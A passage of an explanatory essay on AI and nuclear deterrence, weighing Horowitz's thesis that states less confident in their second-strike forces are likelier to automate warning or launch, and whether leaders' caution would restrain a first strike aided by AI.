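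Horowitz argues that, other things being equal, the more confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. If a state expects enough of its submarines to survive an attack, automated warning or faster launch procedures would add risk for little benefit. It may think that risk worth taking if it fears losing all its nuclear forces in the first half-hour.

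He suggests this may be one reason American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of nuclear command. Russia, by contrast, has been developing its Poseidon torpedo and has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz expects that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could find automation more tempting than states with safer forces.

If he is right, human control of launch depends partly on the survivability of the weapons. AI that made submarines easier to find could lead their owner to automate warning or retaliation, which could eventually take the launch decision away from humans. Agreements on human control would also appeal least to the states that most need them. Horowitz acknowledges that states with insecure forces may refuse to sign because they value the option of an automatic response.

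Horowitz says his thesis is still largely untested. It is hard to test partly because other explanations predict much the same behaviour. Autocratic rulers distrust their soldiers and may prefer machines that cannot disobey, so Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons could come from its form of government. Horowitz attributes that interest partly to Russia's conventional weakness, which is different from doubt about its second strike. Russia has missile submarines and mobile launchers, so by most outside estimates it should be fairly confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

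China may provide a better test because it remains an autocracy while its nuclear forces are growing and should become harder to destroy. Horowitz's thesis predicts that China will become less interested in risky automation as its confidence grows, while the explanation from autocracy predicts little change. Secure democracies that automated their warning and launch procedures would also count against the thesis, as would insecure states that kept theirs under close human control for decades. Either pattern would need to hold across several countries, since Horowitz claims only a tendency.

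Researchers would have to measure a state's confidence separately from its use of AI, because if they treated automation as proof of insecurity, no evidence could disprove the thesis. They could look at how many submarines the state keeps at sea, what its officials say in private records, and how much it spends on helping its forces survive an attack. Such evidence is often secret, and a government may publicly express confidence that its planners do not share.

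### Whether caution would restrain a leader

Defenders of human judgement can reply that a leader who could strike first successfully would probably still refuse. Even a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of 300 warheads would leave 15. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to risk the country on a system that nobody had tested in war and that the enemy would be trying to deceive. Winter-Levy calls such a strike a huge gamble, even for a leader who believes it is certain to succeed.

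Leaders have shown such restraint before. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to attack it. Winter-Levy attributes this to moral, political and international pressures, including the belief that the public would not accept an unprovoked attack. The early American arsenal was also small, so a quick victory was far from certain. This restraint therefore does not show what leaders would do with a nearly perfect advantage.

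Strategists disagree about how effective a first strike would have to be. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 per cent of a rival's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A leader who favours damage limitation might strike without being certain of success, especially if war already seemed unavoidable. When both striking and waiting could be catastrophic, waiting is not clearly the more cautious choice. In the example of reciprocal fear, striking first still meant a loss of 30, but the leader chose it because waiting seemed worse.

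Moral restraint may also weaken if weapons become more accurate. Pimpale argues that precise, low-yield warheads could disarm a country while killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which he considers within the range that governments have accepted in war. An attacker using conventional weapons would not have to break the taboo on nuclear use. Trinkunas and Lin describe the worry that such an attacker might expect the victim to hesitate to retaliate with nuclear weapons, even after losing much of its nuclear force.

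These considerations weaken the case for relying on caution but do not defeat it. Most leaders would probably still hold back in peacetime, because a first strike remains very dangerous and AI findings about hidden weapons are hard to verify. But a threatened government cannot know how cautious a rival leader is, so it has to prepare for one who is less cautious than it hopes. If it prepares by adopting launch on warning or pre-delegating launch authority, those measures could cause a nuclear war even if the rival never meant to attack.
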